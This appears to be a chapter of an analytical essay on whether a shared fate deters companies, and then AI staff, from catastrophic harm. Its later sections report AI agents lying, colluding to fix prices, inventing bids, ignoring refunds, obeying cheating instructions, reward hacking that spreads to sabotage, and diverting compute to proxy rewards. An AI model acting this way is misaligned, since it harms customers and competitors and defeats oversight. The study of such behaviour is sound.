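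Permanently poisoned air is much harder to escape. A sealed building could in principle make its own oxygen, as nuclear submarines do by splitting water with electricity, but submarines return to port for food and repairs. In 1991 eight people sealed themselves inside Biosphere 2, a three-acre glass complex in Arizona whose plants were meant to supply their air and food. In sixteen months the oxygen fell from 21% of the air to about 14%, partly because microbes in the soil were using it up, and the managers had to pump in more from outside. People sheltering from the solvent in our earlier example would have no outside supply.

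They would also run out of spare parts. Pumps, filters and control chips wear out, and the factories that make them depend on thousands of others. Stross has guessed that maintaining modern technology takes at least 100 million people. The true number may be much lower for a community that only needs air, food and light, but it is surely more than 75. A high-tech shelter would therefore eventually fail if industry never recovered, even if the air outside were clean. Its owners could leave and farm, but they would have lost most of what their money had bought.

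People who build shelters to escape a disaster still depend on others to staff them. In *Survival of the Richest* (2022), the writer Douglas Rushkoff describes meeting five wealthy men who wanted advice on surviving a catastrophe. One had nearly finished his bunker and asked how he could keep control of his guards once money was worthless. The men considered locking up the food so that only they could get to it, making the guards wear disciplinary collars, and replacing the guards with robots.

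Moving to Mars would not solve these problems. Mars has almost no oxygen, so settlers would have to live in sealed buildings, and they would need spare parts from Earth for many years. Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX hopes to build a city there, has said that it might take a million people to make it self-sufficient. Even if Earth's air became poisonous, the planet would still have normal gravity and plenty of water, so anyone who could live on Mars without help could live more cheaply in a sealed building on Earth. A Mars colony would be better protected against a disaster that destroyed the Earth's whole surface, but only once it could survive without supplies from Earth.

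The shared-fate limit, though, depends less on whether a shelter works than on whether its owner thinks it will. The manager whose project adds one percentage point to the risk of human extinction faces an expected loss of $100,000. If her bonus were $70,000, she would refuse the project on selfish grounds. If she believed that her bunker gave her an even chance of surviving, her expected loss would fall to $50,000 and she would go ahead, even if she were wrong about the bunker. With the original bonus of $1 million, the bunker makes no difference, because she would have gone ahead anyway.

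A disaster reaches everyone only if it harms every place on Earth and either spreads before people can get to shelter or outlasts their supplies. Permanently poisoned air would do this, as would a powerful AI system that used even the bunkers as raw material. A lasting loss of industry would also reach everyone, though it would not kill everyone. Pollution, famine and most wars do not meet these conditions, and they account for nearly all the harm that companies have done.

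## People who take risks that include their own deaths

People who can't escape a disaster may still be willing to risk one. The directors in Yudkowsky's example press a button that is certain to turn them into paperclips, and hardly anyone would do that on purpose. The outcomes of real decisions are seldom so certain. A project might have a 2% chance of killing everyone, including the directors who approve it, and a 98% chance of making them rich. The argument from stake requires people to care more about avoiding the disaster than about the gain, and they may not when the chance of disaster is small. Most people who climb above Everest's base camp presumably want to live, but they accept the risk even though about one in a hundred die there.

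Nuclear deterrence depends on this difference between choosing a catastrophe and accepting a chance of one. Each side tries to keep the peace by threatening to destroy the other if attacked, though a war would ruin both. Threatening certain suicide isn't very believable, but as the economist Thomas Schelling pointed out, a leader can believably threaten to start something that might get out of hand. No leader has chosen a nuclear war, but some have accepted a large chance of one. President Kennedy later told his adviser Theodore Sorensen that during the 1962 Cuban missile crisis he had put the odds of the Soviet Union going to war at between one in three and even. He went ahead with a naval blockade of Cuba anyway, presumably because he thought backing down was dangerous too.

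### How much risk would be worth taking

The economist Charles Jones has tried to work out how large a chance of extinction would be worth taking for the benefits of advanced AI. In *The A.I. Dilemma* (Jones, 2023; published in an economics journal in 2024), he supposes that AI makes everyone's consumption grow by 10% a year, but that each year of using it carries a 1% chance of killing everyone. He says he made up the risk figure to show how the trade-off works.

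Americans typically value a year of life at about $250,000, roughly six times the $40,000 that the average person consumes in a year. If they use the AI for one more year, they gain 10% more consumption in every year that follows. They also take a 1% chance of losing all those years, each worth six times what they consume, which is like losing 6% of their consumption. The gain is bigger, so they should carry on. But as people get richer, they become willing to pay more to stay alive. They should stop when:

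*δ* × *v* = *g*

Here *δ* is the yearly risk of extinction, *v* is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption, and *g* is the growth rate. With a 1% risk and 10% growth, they should stop when *v* reaches 10. If the risk were 2%, they should never start, because *v* is already six at the outset, and 2% of six is 12%, which is more than the 10% growth rate.

How long it takes *v* to rise from 6 to 10 depends on how quickly extra money stops making people better off. Jones measures a person's wellbeing in a year with a standard formula:

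*u*(*c*) = *ū* + *c*^(1−*γ*) / (1−*γ*)

In this formula, *c* is consumption, with today's American average set at 1, and *ū* is a constant that he chooses to match the value of life. Death scores zero. The number *γ* is called risk aversion, and the higher it is, the faster extra money loses its value. If *γ* is 1, the formula becomes *ū* + log *c*, so every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of wellbeing. If *γ* is 2, it becomes 7 − 1/*c*. The average American then scores 6, someone who consumes twice as much scores 6.5, and nobody can score more than 7, however rich.

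If *γ* is 1, people should use the AI for 40 years. They would become 55 times richer if they survived, but would have a one-in-three chance of going extinct first. If *γ* is 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have taken a 4% risk of extinction. If *γ* is 3, the acceptable risk is about 2%.

Population size does not affect these results, because everyone gets an equal share of both the gain and the loss. A completely selfish person with an average share would therefore make the same choice as someone who cared equally about everybody. This case is about as favourable to the shared-fate limit as possible, because nobody has a private gain to weigh against the public loss, nobody has a rival, and everyone knows the odds. Even so, the limit permits a 2% to 33% chance of extinction, depending on *γ*.

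Rich people should be much more cautious than poor people if *γ* is above 1. At a *γ* of 2, someone who consumes half as much as the average American should accept a yearly risk of up to 4% in exchange for 10% growth. Someone who consumes ten times the average should accept only about 0.14%. If the heads of AI companies were ordinary rich people who wanted only more money, we would expect them to be among the most cautious people.

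But AI might also help people live longer. To study this, Jones uses a second model in which people take the whole risk at once, when they adopt the AI. Without the AI, they would have 2% growth and a life expectancy of 100 years. The table shows the highest chance of extinction worth accepting for different benefits.

| Risk aversion (*γ*) | 10% growth | Infinite wealth | 10% growth and lives twice as long | Infinite wealth and lives twice as long |
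|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 93.4% | 57.2% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 7.1% | 29% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 2.6% | 26.5% | 26.9% |

Infinite wealth is worth little if *γ* is 2. It would raise everyone's score to 7 at once, but ordinary growth would have brought the lifetime average to about 6.5 anyway, counting later years for less. Risking 7 points to gain half a point is worthwhile only if the risk is below about 7%. Extra years of life don't lose their value in the same way, so doubling life expectancy raises the acceptable risk to around 30%.

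Jones also tries giving the distant future more weight. This lowers the acceptable risk if AI doesn't lengthen lives, since extinction would destroy more that matters, but raises it above 90% if AI does. He shows why the figure gets so high with a simpler example in which the same number of people are born each year and AI doubles how long they live. A planner who adds up everyone's wellbeing would then accept a risk of up to 50%.

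Probably few people would agree. The philosopher Nick Bostrom observes that few of us would flip a coin to decide between doubling the rest of our lives and dying immediately. Jones admits another weakness in his models, which treat a 10% chance of extinction as no worse than the certain death of 10% of the population. The two are the same for a selfish person, but many people think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the acceptable risks are lower.

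### The comparison with surgery

Bostrom (2026) nevertheless thinks that the chance of a much longer life could justify enormous risks. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, he asks when launching a superintelligence, meaning an AI system far more capable than any human, would be best for people already alive. About 170,000 people die every day, and nearly everyone now living will be dead within a century if medicine doesn't improve dramatically. Bostrom compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for a patient who will otherwise die of heart disease, whereas other writers have compared it to playing Russian roulette.

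He assumes that people have 40 years left on average. If a superintelligence could cure ageing and give everyone the death rate of a healthy 20-year-old, they could expect about 1,400 years. Launching it with a risk *x* of killing everyone would then increase life expectancy if:

(1 − *x*) × 1,400 > 40

This holds for any risk below about 97%. The result depends heavily on the 1,400-year figure. If superintelligence added only 20 years to people's lives, the threshold would be 33%.

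Launching now can be better than never launching and still be much too risky, because people could wait until the technology is safer. Suppose the risk today is 50%, and ten years of research would cut it to 20%. At current death rates, about 22% of people would die during the wait. The average person could expect about 700 years of life from an immediate launch and 880 from a launch in ten years, so waiting is better. If the risk were 10% today and 4% in ten years, the average person could expect about 1,260 years from an immediate launch and 1,060 from the later one, so waiting would lose more years of life than it saved.

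Bostrom models many different rates of progress. The best delay is usually less than ten years, though it gets longer if the risk starts high and falls slowly, or if people care less about the distant future. He expects safety research to go fastest once researchers can study the finished system, so under many of his assumptions the best plan is to build the system quickly and then pause for months or a few years before releasing it.

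The shared-fate limit relies on people's fear of death, but if they are going to die anyway, the same fear can be a reason to take the gamble. A selfish director with fifteen years to live would do better to launch at any risk below 99% than never to launch. Old age already weakened the elderly director's stake in the solvent example, and Bostrom's argument would give a man like him a reason to hurry. Bostrom acknowledges that young, healthy people can wait longer. Those who take part in a successful launch might also receive an unusually large share of the profits and glory.

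Critics have replied that the same arithmetic would justify acts that almost everyone would find monstrous, such as killing 97% of humanity today to give the other 3% a life expectancy of 1,400 years, since 3% of 1,400 is 42, slightly more than 40. A lottery in which everyone has the same chance is perhaps fairer than a massacre, but the calculation includes neither fairness nor whether humanity continues.

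Others object that besides long lives for themselves, people want their children to live and the world to go on, as Scheffler's thought experiments about the end of humanity suggest. Bostrom replies that people also love their parents, who would gain from an early launch, so concern for parents and concern for children might roughly cancel out. This doesn't address the wish for humanity to have a future, and he deliberately leaves out future generations. He presents the paper as one view of the problem and says it doesn't imply any particular policy on its own. Still, the argument needs no moral defence as a description of how a selfish person might reason.

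### AI companies that fear their own products

The companies that build the most advanced AI are the best current test of whether a shared fate limits harmful companies. If an AI system killed everyone, it would kill their leaders and staff too. Many of these people also foresee the danger, unlike von Sochocky, the inventor of radium paint.

Jacob Coxon, a 27-year-old researcher who had spent three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned in September 2026. He wrote on X that both companies were "gambling with our lives", and that he had heard executives express fears in private that they toned down for the press. About 100 million people saw his posts, according to Fortune's *'Gambling with our lives'* (2026).

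The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct and that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Stanciuc (2026) reports in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* that Hubinger personally put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade. Hubinger thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to find one. Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) add in *AISN #81*, a newsletter from the Center for AI Safety, that he considered current models low-risk.

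Joe Benton had left Anthropic's safety team two weeks earlier to join METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. In *Why I left Anthropic’s safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, Benton (2026) says many of his former colleagues are terrified of what they are building. He is sure that Hubinger, his former manager, means what he says, because Hubinger was working on these problems long before there was much money in AI. Benton also points out that the chief executives of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind have all called for the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority.

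Coxon says many people at OpenAI keep building AI because they haven't really taken in what is at stake. People at Anthropic have taken it in, Coxon says, but believe they must get there first because nobody else will act responsibly. Benton describes safety researchers who feel trapped because less conscientious people will take their places if they stop, but they may take part in an enormous harm if they carry on.

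Hubinger's 10% is an estimate of the danger from AI regardless of who builds it, not of the danger Anthropic adds. Suppose the chance of extinction is 12% with Anthropic in the race and would be 14% without it, because more reckless companies would lead. Its staff are then making everyone safer, themselves included, which is the effect their fear of death should have under the argument from stake. Suppose instead that the chance would be 9% without Anthropic, because its presence makes the other companies go faster. The staff are then adding three percentage points to their own risk of death while believing they are reducing it.

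Nobody can measure which of these is closer to the truth. People with a stake in the outcome have a reason to want the right answer, but they don't necessarily know what it is. Coxon and Hubinger have the same stake and agree about the danger, but one left and the other stayed.

An individual employee's personal stake is also tiny. Suppose a researcher has 50 years left to live, and her decision to stay or leave changes the chance of extinction by a hundredth of a percentage point, which is a large effect for one person. Her own expected gain or loss is less than two days of life. A good salary or a reluctance to look for another job could easily outweigh that. If she bases her decision on the risk of extinction, she is almost certainly doing so out of concern for other people.

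One reason to distrust the argument that a careful company should stay in the race is that it is convenient for anyone who already wants to build AI. Another is that several companies make it about themselves, and they can't all be the most careful. Yoshua Bengio, whose research helped to create modern AI, admits that he played down his colleagues' warnings for years because he couldn't face the thought that his life's work might do harm. Bengio (2026), in *If you prioritize safety, leave frontier AI companies*, says that he believed what he needed to believe to keep doing work he loved. He changed his mind after ChatGPT came out, and he found it unbearable to think of the future his children and grandchildren might face.

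The companies' requests to governments are ambiguous evidence of their motives. In September 2026 Sam Altman of OpenAI and Dario Amodei of Anthropic addressed the UN Security Council, and Bengio says their speeches were very similar to his own, in which he called for a slowdown. People sincerely trying to reduce the risk would ask for a slowdown, but so would the selfish managers in our earlier example, who wanted a law against their own projects. Both would keep building until the law passed. Benton adds that companies might break competition law if they agreed among themselves to slow down.

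It would be more telling if a company gave something up without waiting for the others. Anthropic pledged to halt development if it could not control the risks of its models, but it has dropped the pledge, according to The Straits Times' *‘They’re playing with our lives’* (2026). A company might drop such a pledge because it thinks stopping alone would only help its rivals. Even so, the pledge was one of the few cases where fear of a shared disaster would have committed the company to a particular action.

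Investors haven't restrained Anthropic either. In November 2026 they bought more than $81 billion of its shares in the largest public offering on record. The day before, a statement was published about the risks the company was taking. *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that it now has more than 1,000 signatories, including Nobel laureates. Investors may not believe the warnings. But even an investor who believed there was a 10% chance of extinction would have no selfish reason to avoid the shares. Government bonds would also be worthless if everyone died, so she only needs to compare the two investments in the futures where she survives. Her purchase also makes almost no difference to what the company does.

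The staff whom Benton describes are frightened, and some of them would probably stop if they thought it would help, so the AI companies don't show that people are indifferent to their own deaths. The premise that most clearly fails is that staff can prevent the harm by their own choice, or at least that they believe they can. For limiting what companies do, this failure is as serious as indifference would be, because the frightened staff are still building the technology.

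### Leaving, and who remains

In October 2026 Bengio urged researchers who put safety first to leave the leading AI companies. He accepts that they have real reasons to stay, above all access to information and resources that outsiders lack. But he thinks safety work inside the companies isn't slowing the race enough, partly because it can conflict with releasing the next model. He rejects the claim that the United States must beat China, and each American company's claim that it must beat the others, because he thinks none of them is ready to build advanced AI safely.

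Bengio also compares the situation with 1946, when the United States offered to put atomic weapons under international control. The plan failed within a year because neither side would leave the race first. The comparison supports his view that the race was a choice, but also supports the people who doubt that anyone will stop alone. Bengio has an interest in the outcome, since he founded LawZero, a non-profit trying to build safer AI that wants to hire the people he is addressing.

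Bengio writes that no level of risk of catastrophe is acceptable. Jones and Bostrom would each accept some risk if the benefits were large enough, so they could disagree with Bengio about whether to build a system even if all three agreed on the odds of catastrophe.

Resigning is a form of refusal, and its effect depends partly on who fills the job. Coxon quit publicly and called for a temporary ban, if necessary, on making models more capable. Speaking out probably had more effect than leaving the job. In a Time interview that Bengio quotes, he said many of his former colleagues had accepted that the race was happening and thought the best they could do was keep their heads down and make their own work as safe as possible.

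The AI researcher Andrew Critch expects between 1% and 10% of people to accept the replacement of humans by machines, even though it would eventually kill them too. In *My motivation and theory of change for working in AI healthtech* (2024), he says that more than 1% of AI developers, and maybe as many as 10%, seem to feel all right about causing human extinction to achieve other goals. He bases this personal impression on conversations with hundreds of colleagues, many of whom told him that humanity probably doesn't deserve to survive.

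Those colleagues aren't a random sample, and people can easily say such a thing over dinner without being willing to act on it. Critch also groups together several different attitudes. Some people see AI systems as humanity's children, or are angry about what humans have done to other species. Others are selfish or short-sighted, and he compares them to tobacco and oil executives. Only the people who welcome replacement would go ahead if they were certain that it would kill everyone. The selfish ones may expect to die before it matters.

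Even the bottom of Critch's range could matter, because a dangerous project doesn't need many people. If 50,000 people worldwide had the skills to work on the most advanced AI, 1% of them would be 500, enough to staff a company. They would still need money and computers, which mostly belong to people who want to live.

Appeals like Bengio's could also raise the share of employees who wouldn't mind the end of humanity. Suppose 50 of a company's 1,000 employees wouldn't mind. If 500 of the others resign over safety and the company doesn't replace them, that share doubles from 5% to 10%, and fewer people remain to object in meetings or call a journalist. Losing half its staff should also slow the company down a good deal, unless it finds another way to get the work done.

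## What changes when AI does the work of staff

If the employees who object to a company's harmful conduct leave, the company could give their work to AI agents. *AI staff* are agents that do the work of employees or managers in a company that still has human owners. They have no personal stake in the harm the company does, because they can't breathe poisoned air, go to prison or lose a pension. Whether replacing human staff with AI makes the company more dangerous depends on how much the human staff were restraining it, and why.

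### Employees who expose fraud

Some of the best figures on what employees do about wrongdoing come from research on fraud. In *Who Blows the Whistle on Corporate Fraud?*, Dyck, Morse and Zingales (2009) studied 216 alleged frauds at large American companies between 1996 and 2004, including Enron and WorldCom. They read about 800 news articles per case to identify who first exposed the fraud. Employees did so in 17% of cases, the media and industry regulators in 13% each, auditors in 10%, and the Securities and Exchange Commission, which polices the stock market, in 7%. Shareholders exposed only 3%. Their money was usually at stake, but they seldom knew about the fraud, whereas employees come across evidence in their ordinary work.

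The 17% may be too low, because some employees may have secretly tipped off journalists who then got the credit. The sample also leaves out frauds that stayed hidden and those that never happened because an accountant refused to sign something. Nobody knows how common such refusals are, and they may well restrain companies more than whistleblowing does.

Very little of this whistleblowing can be motivated by a personal stake in the harm. Suppose a hospital overcharges Medicare, the public health insurer for older Americans, by $100 million. The fraud costs the clerk who discovers it less than a dollar, because the loss is spread over roughly 150 million taxpayers. But American law gives people who expose frauds against the government between 15% and 30% of the money recovered, so the clerk could collect at least $15 million. In healthcare, where such rewards are most likely, employees exposed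 41% of the frauds, compared with 14% in other industries. The employees in the sample who won these cases received $46.7 million on average.

Many of the others had a different selfish reason: they had become involved in a fraud and wanted to avoid legal liability. Liability is a personal loss, but prosecutors and courts impose it, so without the law there would be no such loss, however many people the fraud hurt.

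Whistleblowing also put employees' careers at risk. In 45% of the cases that employees exposed, they stayed anonymous. Of those who gave their names, 82% said the company had fired them, forced them out or significantly changed their duties, and many said they wouldn't do it again. Dyck and colleagues found no sign that the legal protection Congress gave whistleblowers in 2002 made any difference. People who came forward despite that risk, with no prospect of reward, were probably acting partly from conscience, though some may have been angry with their boss.

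Employees might speak up more readily about a danger to their own children than about falsified accounts. DuPont is a discouraging example because its scientists knew a good deal about PFOA, yet the public had to learn about it from lawsuits.

Rewards and the threat of prison would not work on an AI agent as they do on a clerk. Neither would the fear of dismissal, which might make it easier for an agent to refuse than for a person with a mortgage. But AI staff would also change what the remaining humans know. Suppose 200 clerks handle a hospital's bills, and each has a 1% chance of noticing and reporting a fraud. The chance that at least one of them reports it is 87%. If agents take over the billing and five people supervise them, that chance falls to 5%, even if the five are as honest and observant as the clerks were.

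### The same dishonest instructions for people and AI

*Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025) compared people and AI models doing the same job. In one task, participants saw ten rolls of a die and earned one cent for each point they reported. The rolls added up to 35, so an honest report earned 35 cents, while reporting ten sixes would earn 60.

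The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for someone else to do the reporting. They gave these instructions to AI models and to another 975 people, who had a financial incentive to follow them. In a second experiment, which imitated a tax return, participants earned money by sorting numbers, declared their income, and paid the Red Cross 35% of what they declared.

When told to cheat as much as possible, people complied only about 25% to 40% of the time. AI models complied about 95% of the time in the die task and 60% in the tax task. The wording of the instructions doesn't explain the difference, because it remained when people and AI models received each other's instructions.

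The people who refused had nothing to fear from the cheating, and they gave up money by staying honest. Their restraint must have come from conscience, or from not wanting to think of themselves as cheats. This complicates the argument from stake, because it suggests that the most useful thing human staff bring to a company has little to do with sharing its victims' fate.

The models were GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3, all now old, and the sums were tiny. An AI model might also treat a die game as harmless but refuse to falsify a safety report. So we can't use the percentages to estimate how often today's AI staff would obey a criminal order, though they do show that obedience can differ greatly between people and machines doing the same job.

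That difference can grow in a company. If a fraud needs five employees and each independently has a 40% chance of agreeing to take part, all five will agree only 1% of the time. Five agents that each comply 95% of the time would all agree 77% of the time if they also decided independently. Agents running on the same model would tend to comply or refuse together, so the true figure could be closer to 95%.

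Some frauds need only one willing person, though, and a manager can keep asking until he finds one. If he can ask three employees, and each has the same 40% chance of agreeing, he will succeed 78% of the time. Human refusal therefore protects much better against harms that need many people's help than against harms that need only one person's.

AI staff may also change what managers ask for. In two further experiments, Köbis and colleagues let people hand the die reports to a simple computer program. About 95% of people were honest when they reported the rolls themselves. When they had to give the program an explicit rule for each number, about 75% were honest. When they only had to set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit", which let them cheat without spelling out how, about 15% chose full accuracy.

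When people wrote their instructions in ordinary language, they asked machines to cheat no more than they asked other people to in the die task, and only slightly more in the tax task. But a manager who tells an agent to raise profits by 10% this quarter comes close to turning the dial toward profit. A human subordinate given the same target would have to think of the fraud herself, and would carry the guilt and the legal risk.

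### AI agents running a business

Several tests in 2026 gave AI agents a profit goal and let them choose the methods. The best known is Vending-Bench, in which an agent runs a simulated vending machine business for a year, ordering stock, setting prices and paying a daily fee. According to Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2*, the newer version adds complications such as suppliers who try to exploit the agent. In Arena, the competitive version, several agents sell to the same customers and can email one another.

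*Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce* (Li, Acquisti and colleagues, 2026) analysed 2,583 emails between agents in 20 runs of Arena. The agents ran on 13 models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. Each agent began with $500 and instructions to run its business profitably. The instructions neither encouraged nor forbade lying or collusion.

About 12.6% of the emails contained a false claim, manipulation, collusion or a threat. The researchers used an AI model to classify the emails and checked factual claims against the simulation's records. When they repeated the analysis with models from two other developers, they got 11.5% and 10.4%. The rate ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% depending on which model sent the emails, though some models had sent only a few dozen.

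In one of the emails, Claude Opus 4.6, trading as "Charlie Downs", invited a business run by Gemini 3 Pro to join several competitors in charging $2.50 for standard items and $3 for water. An agreement like that between human business owners can be a crime in the United States.

Most of the bad emails were less dramatic. About two thirds contained a false statement of fact, typically about a payment or delivery that the agent said it had made. The agents could have checked all 137 false claims about payments in their bank records, and in 73% of cases the agent had looked at the records within the previous simulated day. The main analysis found no explicit intent to deceive in the reasoning that accompanied the false claims, so some of them may have been careless. But 69 emails that looked innocent came with reasoning in which the agent knowingly misrepresented something. The researchers saw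 only summaries of the reasoning, so they probably missed some deception.

An agent was more likely to send a bad email if it had recently received one from the same competitor. The odds rose by 65%, which would raise a 12% chance to about 18%. If the link is causal, a company that uses dishonest AI staff could make its competitors' AI staff less honest too. Li and colleagues found no evidence that more capable models behaved worse overall, or that they took special advantage of weaker ones.

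Newer models have behaved badly in the same simulation. In June 2026, Claude Fable 5 competed with Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 and was the only model to start price-fixing, according to *Fable 5 on Vending-Bench*, a report by Andon Labs, which built the simulation. It also planned to make a rival dependent on it for supplies so it could dictate the rival's prices. In Andon Labs' other business simulations, it formed price-fixing cartels in 9 of 12 runs.

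That August, Claude Opus 5 finished with an average of $11,182, more than any earlier model. It invented rival bids to pressure suppliers, broke agreements with competing agents and ignored complaints from customers who were owed refunds, according to TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks*. Vending Times' *AI models collude, break deals in simulated vending competition* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, a competing model, suggested a minimum price and soon sold below it.

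None of these tests includes the human comparison needed to interpret the results. Many human buyers bluff to suppliers about having a lower offer, and human managers ran the cartels of the past. The instructions can also encourage ruthlessness. In an earlier test reported by the Nigerian newspaper BusinessDay, Claude Opus 4.6 was told to do "whatever it takes" to maximise its bank balance. An employee might take the same words as permission to bluff, or as a figure of speech.

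It also matters that the customers who went without refunds were simulated. In 2025 Anthropic let an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, run a small shop in its office for about a month. The model let customers talk it into discounts and sold some goods below cost. Models have become much better at business since then, so the shop is weak evidence about current ones, but it suggests that an agent may not treat real people as it treats simulated competitors.

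### An agent whose reward survives the disaster

None of these simulations includes a disaster that would hurt the agent's own company along with everyone else. Gabor Pinter, an economist at the Bank for International Settlements, has built a mathematical model of that situation. In Pinter (2026), *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline*, companies give AI agents computing capacity to do useful work, and the agents may divert some of it to a task that nobody authorised. Each agent chooses how much to divert so as to maximise:

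*m*(*X*) × Π(*A* − *b*) + *f*(*b*)

Here *A* is the agent's total capacity, *b* is the amount it diverts, and Π is the profit from the capacity that remains. The term *f*(*b*) is a *proxy reward*, something the agent values but its owner doesn't. A coding agent might earn this reward by passing software tests without fixing the software.

The more capacity all the agents divert, the more likely they are to cause a common loss, such as the failure of a computer system that every company uses. *X* is the total capacity diverted, and *m*(*X*) is the share of profit that people can expect to keep given this risk. For example, if there is a 25% chance of an event that destroys 80% of output, *m* is 0.8. The loss doesn't reduce the proxy reward, because the agent has already passed its tests.

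In Pinter's main version, each extra unit of diverted capacity adds less to the proxy reward than the one before. The agent stops diverting when the next unit would cost as much in expected profit as it adds in reward:

*m* × marginal profit = *ψ* / (*b*₀ + *b*)

The number *ψ* measures how much the agent cares about the proxy reward, and *b*₀ determines how quickly the extra reward shrinks. Suppose marginal profit is always 1, *ψ* is 2 and *b*₀ is 1. Without risk, *m* is 1 and the agent diverts one unit, because 2 / (1 + 1) = 1. If risk lowers *m* to 0.8, the agent diverts 1.5 units, because 2 / (1 + 1.5) = 0.8. It diverts more because honest work has become less valuable while the reward for cheating hasn't changed.

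The extra cheating then raises the risk again. Suppose *m* is 0.8 when agents divert one unit each, and the risk grows with total diversion in the way Pinter assumes. When they all move to 1.5 units, *m* drops to about 0.72, which makes 1.8 units worthwhile. Diversion keeps rising until it settles at about 2.2 units each, more than twice what they would divert if there were no danger.

Holding marginal profit at 1 leaves out the effect of diversion on wages. When agents divert capacity, companies have less use for workers, so wages fall. Cheaper labour makes the remaining useful AI work more profitable, which gives agents a reason to do more of it. This effect, which Pinter calls price discipline, weakens the feedback but may not stop it. With one set of illustrative numbers, the same economy can settle with agents diverting about 3% of their capacity or about 87%, depending on what they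 expect other agents to do.

An obvious remedy is to have the disaster reduce the agent's proxy reward too. If the common loss reduces the reward by the same proportion as profit, *m* multiplies both terms and cancels out of the agent's choice. In the simplified case, the agent then diverts one unit whether *m* is 1 or 0.8. If the reward is only half as exposed as profit, the agent diverts 1.25 units.

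So exposure to the loss stops the feedback, but the agent still diverts the original unit, which adds to everyone's danger. That danger gives a small agent no reason to hold back, because its own choice hardly changes the total. The same free-rider problem led the managers to pursue risky projects, even though they would have died in the disaster they were making more likely. Giving AI staff something to lose would put them in the position of those managers, which is a modest improvement.

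An executive who will receive a cash bonus in December, before a disaster expected in March, is in much the same position as Pinter's agent if the disaster destroys only the company. If it would kill her, her reward is exposed, because the money is worth little to her. Human staff therefore have an advantage over unexposed AI staff mainly in disasters that reach them personally, and most of the harm in this story so far has not.

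A controller that directs agents at many companies would be large enough to notice its own effect on the common risk. Pinter finds that this could make it divert less. But it would also notice that diversion lowers the wages its companies pay, which could make it divert more, and either effect can be stronger. Such a controller is a realistic possibility because many companies already use the same few AI models, though agents that run on one model don't necessarily act as one controller.

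The model shows what could happen but doesn't establish how likely it is. To get plausible numbers, Pinter asked four AI models for estimates. Their central estimates implied that agents divert 1% to 7% of their capacity, that the chance of a common loss in a year is 0.1% to 1.3%, and that the feedback adds almost nothing. Some of their more pessimistic scenarios produced a chance of loss above two thirds. AI models' estimates of how far to trust AI models are weak evidence for either result. Pinter suggests measuring how much capacity real agents divert, and how they respond to different rewards and prices.

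### Trained values in place of a stake

If human staff restrain companies mostly through conscience and fear of the law, AI staff could restrain them without having a stake in the outcome, as long as their developers gave them something that worked like a conscience. Anthropic tries to do this with its constitution, a document that sets out how its Claude models should behave and why. The version published in January 2026 points out that people who seized power illegitimately have needed the cooperation of soldiers, officials and other ordinary people, which AI could make unnecessary. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the many hands needed to seize power and to refuse to help, as a soldier might refuse to fire on peaceful protesters. Claude is supposed to refuse even if the request comes from Anthropic.

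This could be a better safeguard than shared fate, since a model with such values, like the well-trained agents at the third solvent company, would also object to harms that spare the people in charge. Developers can test a model thousands of times before anyone relies on it, which no employer can do with a new recruit, and the model doesn't need wages to support a family.

However, the constitution covers only part of what human staff do. Employees can refuse to take part in a fraud, and they can also report it to a journalist or a regulator. Anthropic wants Claude to refuse openly when it objects, but for now to rule out reporting misconduct to outsiders without authorisation, because Anthropic doesn't yet trust Claude's judgement enough. This caution is reasonable, since an agent that misread accounts could ruin innocent people at a thousand companies in the same week. But a company could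 respond to a refusal by giving the job to someone else, and nobody outside would hear of it.

Whether the values hold up in practice depends on how well training carries over to new situations. The constitution gives an employee's refusal to break competition law as another example of the kind of refusal it describes. Five months later, Claude Fable 5 set up cartels in a simulation. Good behaviour in one version doesn't guarantee it in the next. Andon Labs had found that Opus 4.8 largely stopped using the deceptive and power-seeking tactics of earlier Claude models, but that these tactics returned in Fable 5.

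Values can also fail to carry over from conversation to work. *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking* (MacDiarmid et al., 2025), written mostly by researchers at Anthropic, describes an experimental model that learned to cheat on programming tasks and then began to misbehave in other ways, including sabotage. Safety training on ordinary chat made the model behave well in tests that resembled chat, but some of the misbehaviour remained when it worked as an agent, as AI staff would.

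The older models in the cheating experiments responded poorly to general principles. Köbis and colleagues reminded them that dishonesty violates fairness and integrity, but in the die task three of the four still usually cheated when told to. The only message that got all four to usually report honestly was an explicit ban on misreporting die rolls, placed at the end of the user's instructions. A company can't write a ban like that for every crime its staff might commit, and a dishonest manager wouldn't want to. Because these instructions were added after training, the results are only indirect evidence about values that training instils.

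The results for teams of agents are more encouraging. The earlier experiment by Shen and colleagues, in which teams behaved less ethically than single agents, used Claude Opus 4.1. When they repeated it with the newer Opus 4.5, the gap almost disappeared in two of the three settings. On a scale from 0 to 1, it fell from 0.48 to 0.05 for business consultants, and from 0.15 to 0.01 for a team designing a system to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis.

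In the third setting, a team built a news recommendation system whose most popular articles tended to be false. Both the single agents and the teams did better with Opus 4.5, but the gap between them stayed at 0.14. In one run with the older model, an agent devised a test that favoured misinformation and asked a colleague to approve it. The colleague had written a more balanced test but approved the proposal without comment. Human committees also approve proposals this way, as Harvey's executives did.

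No experiment can show directly whether AI staff would refuse to manufacture the solvent from the earlier example or to help someone seize a country. Misconduct in a vending simulation may not predict what they would do, because a model may misbehave in small ways but refuse to do serious harm, just as a person who exaggerates his expenses may still refuse to take part in a murder. Developers can also train models hardest against the worst cases.

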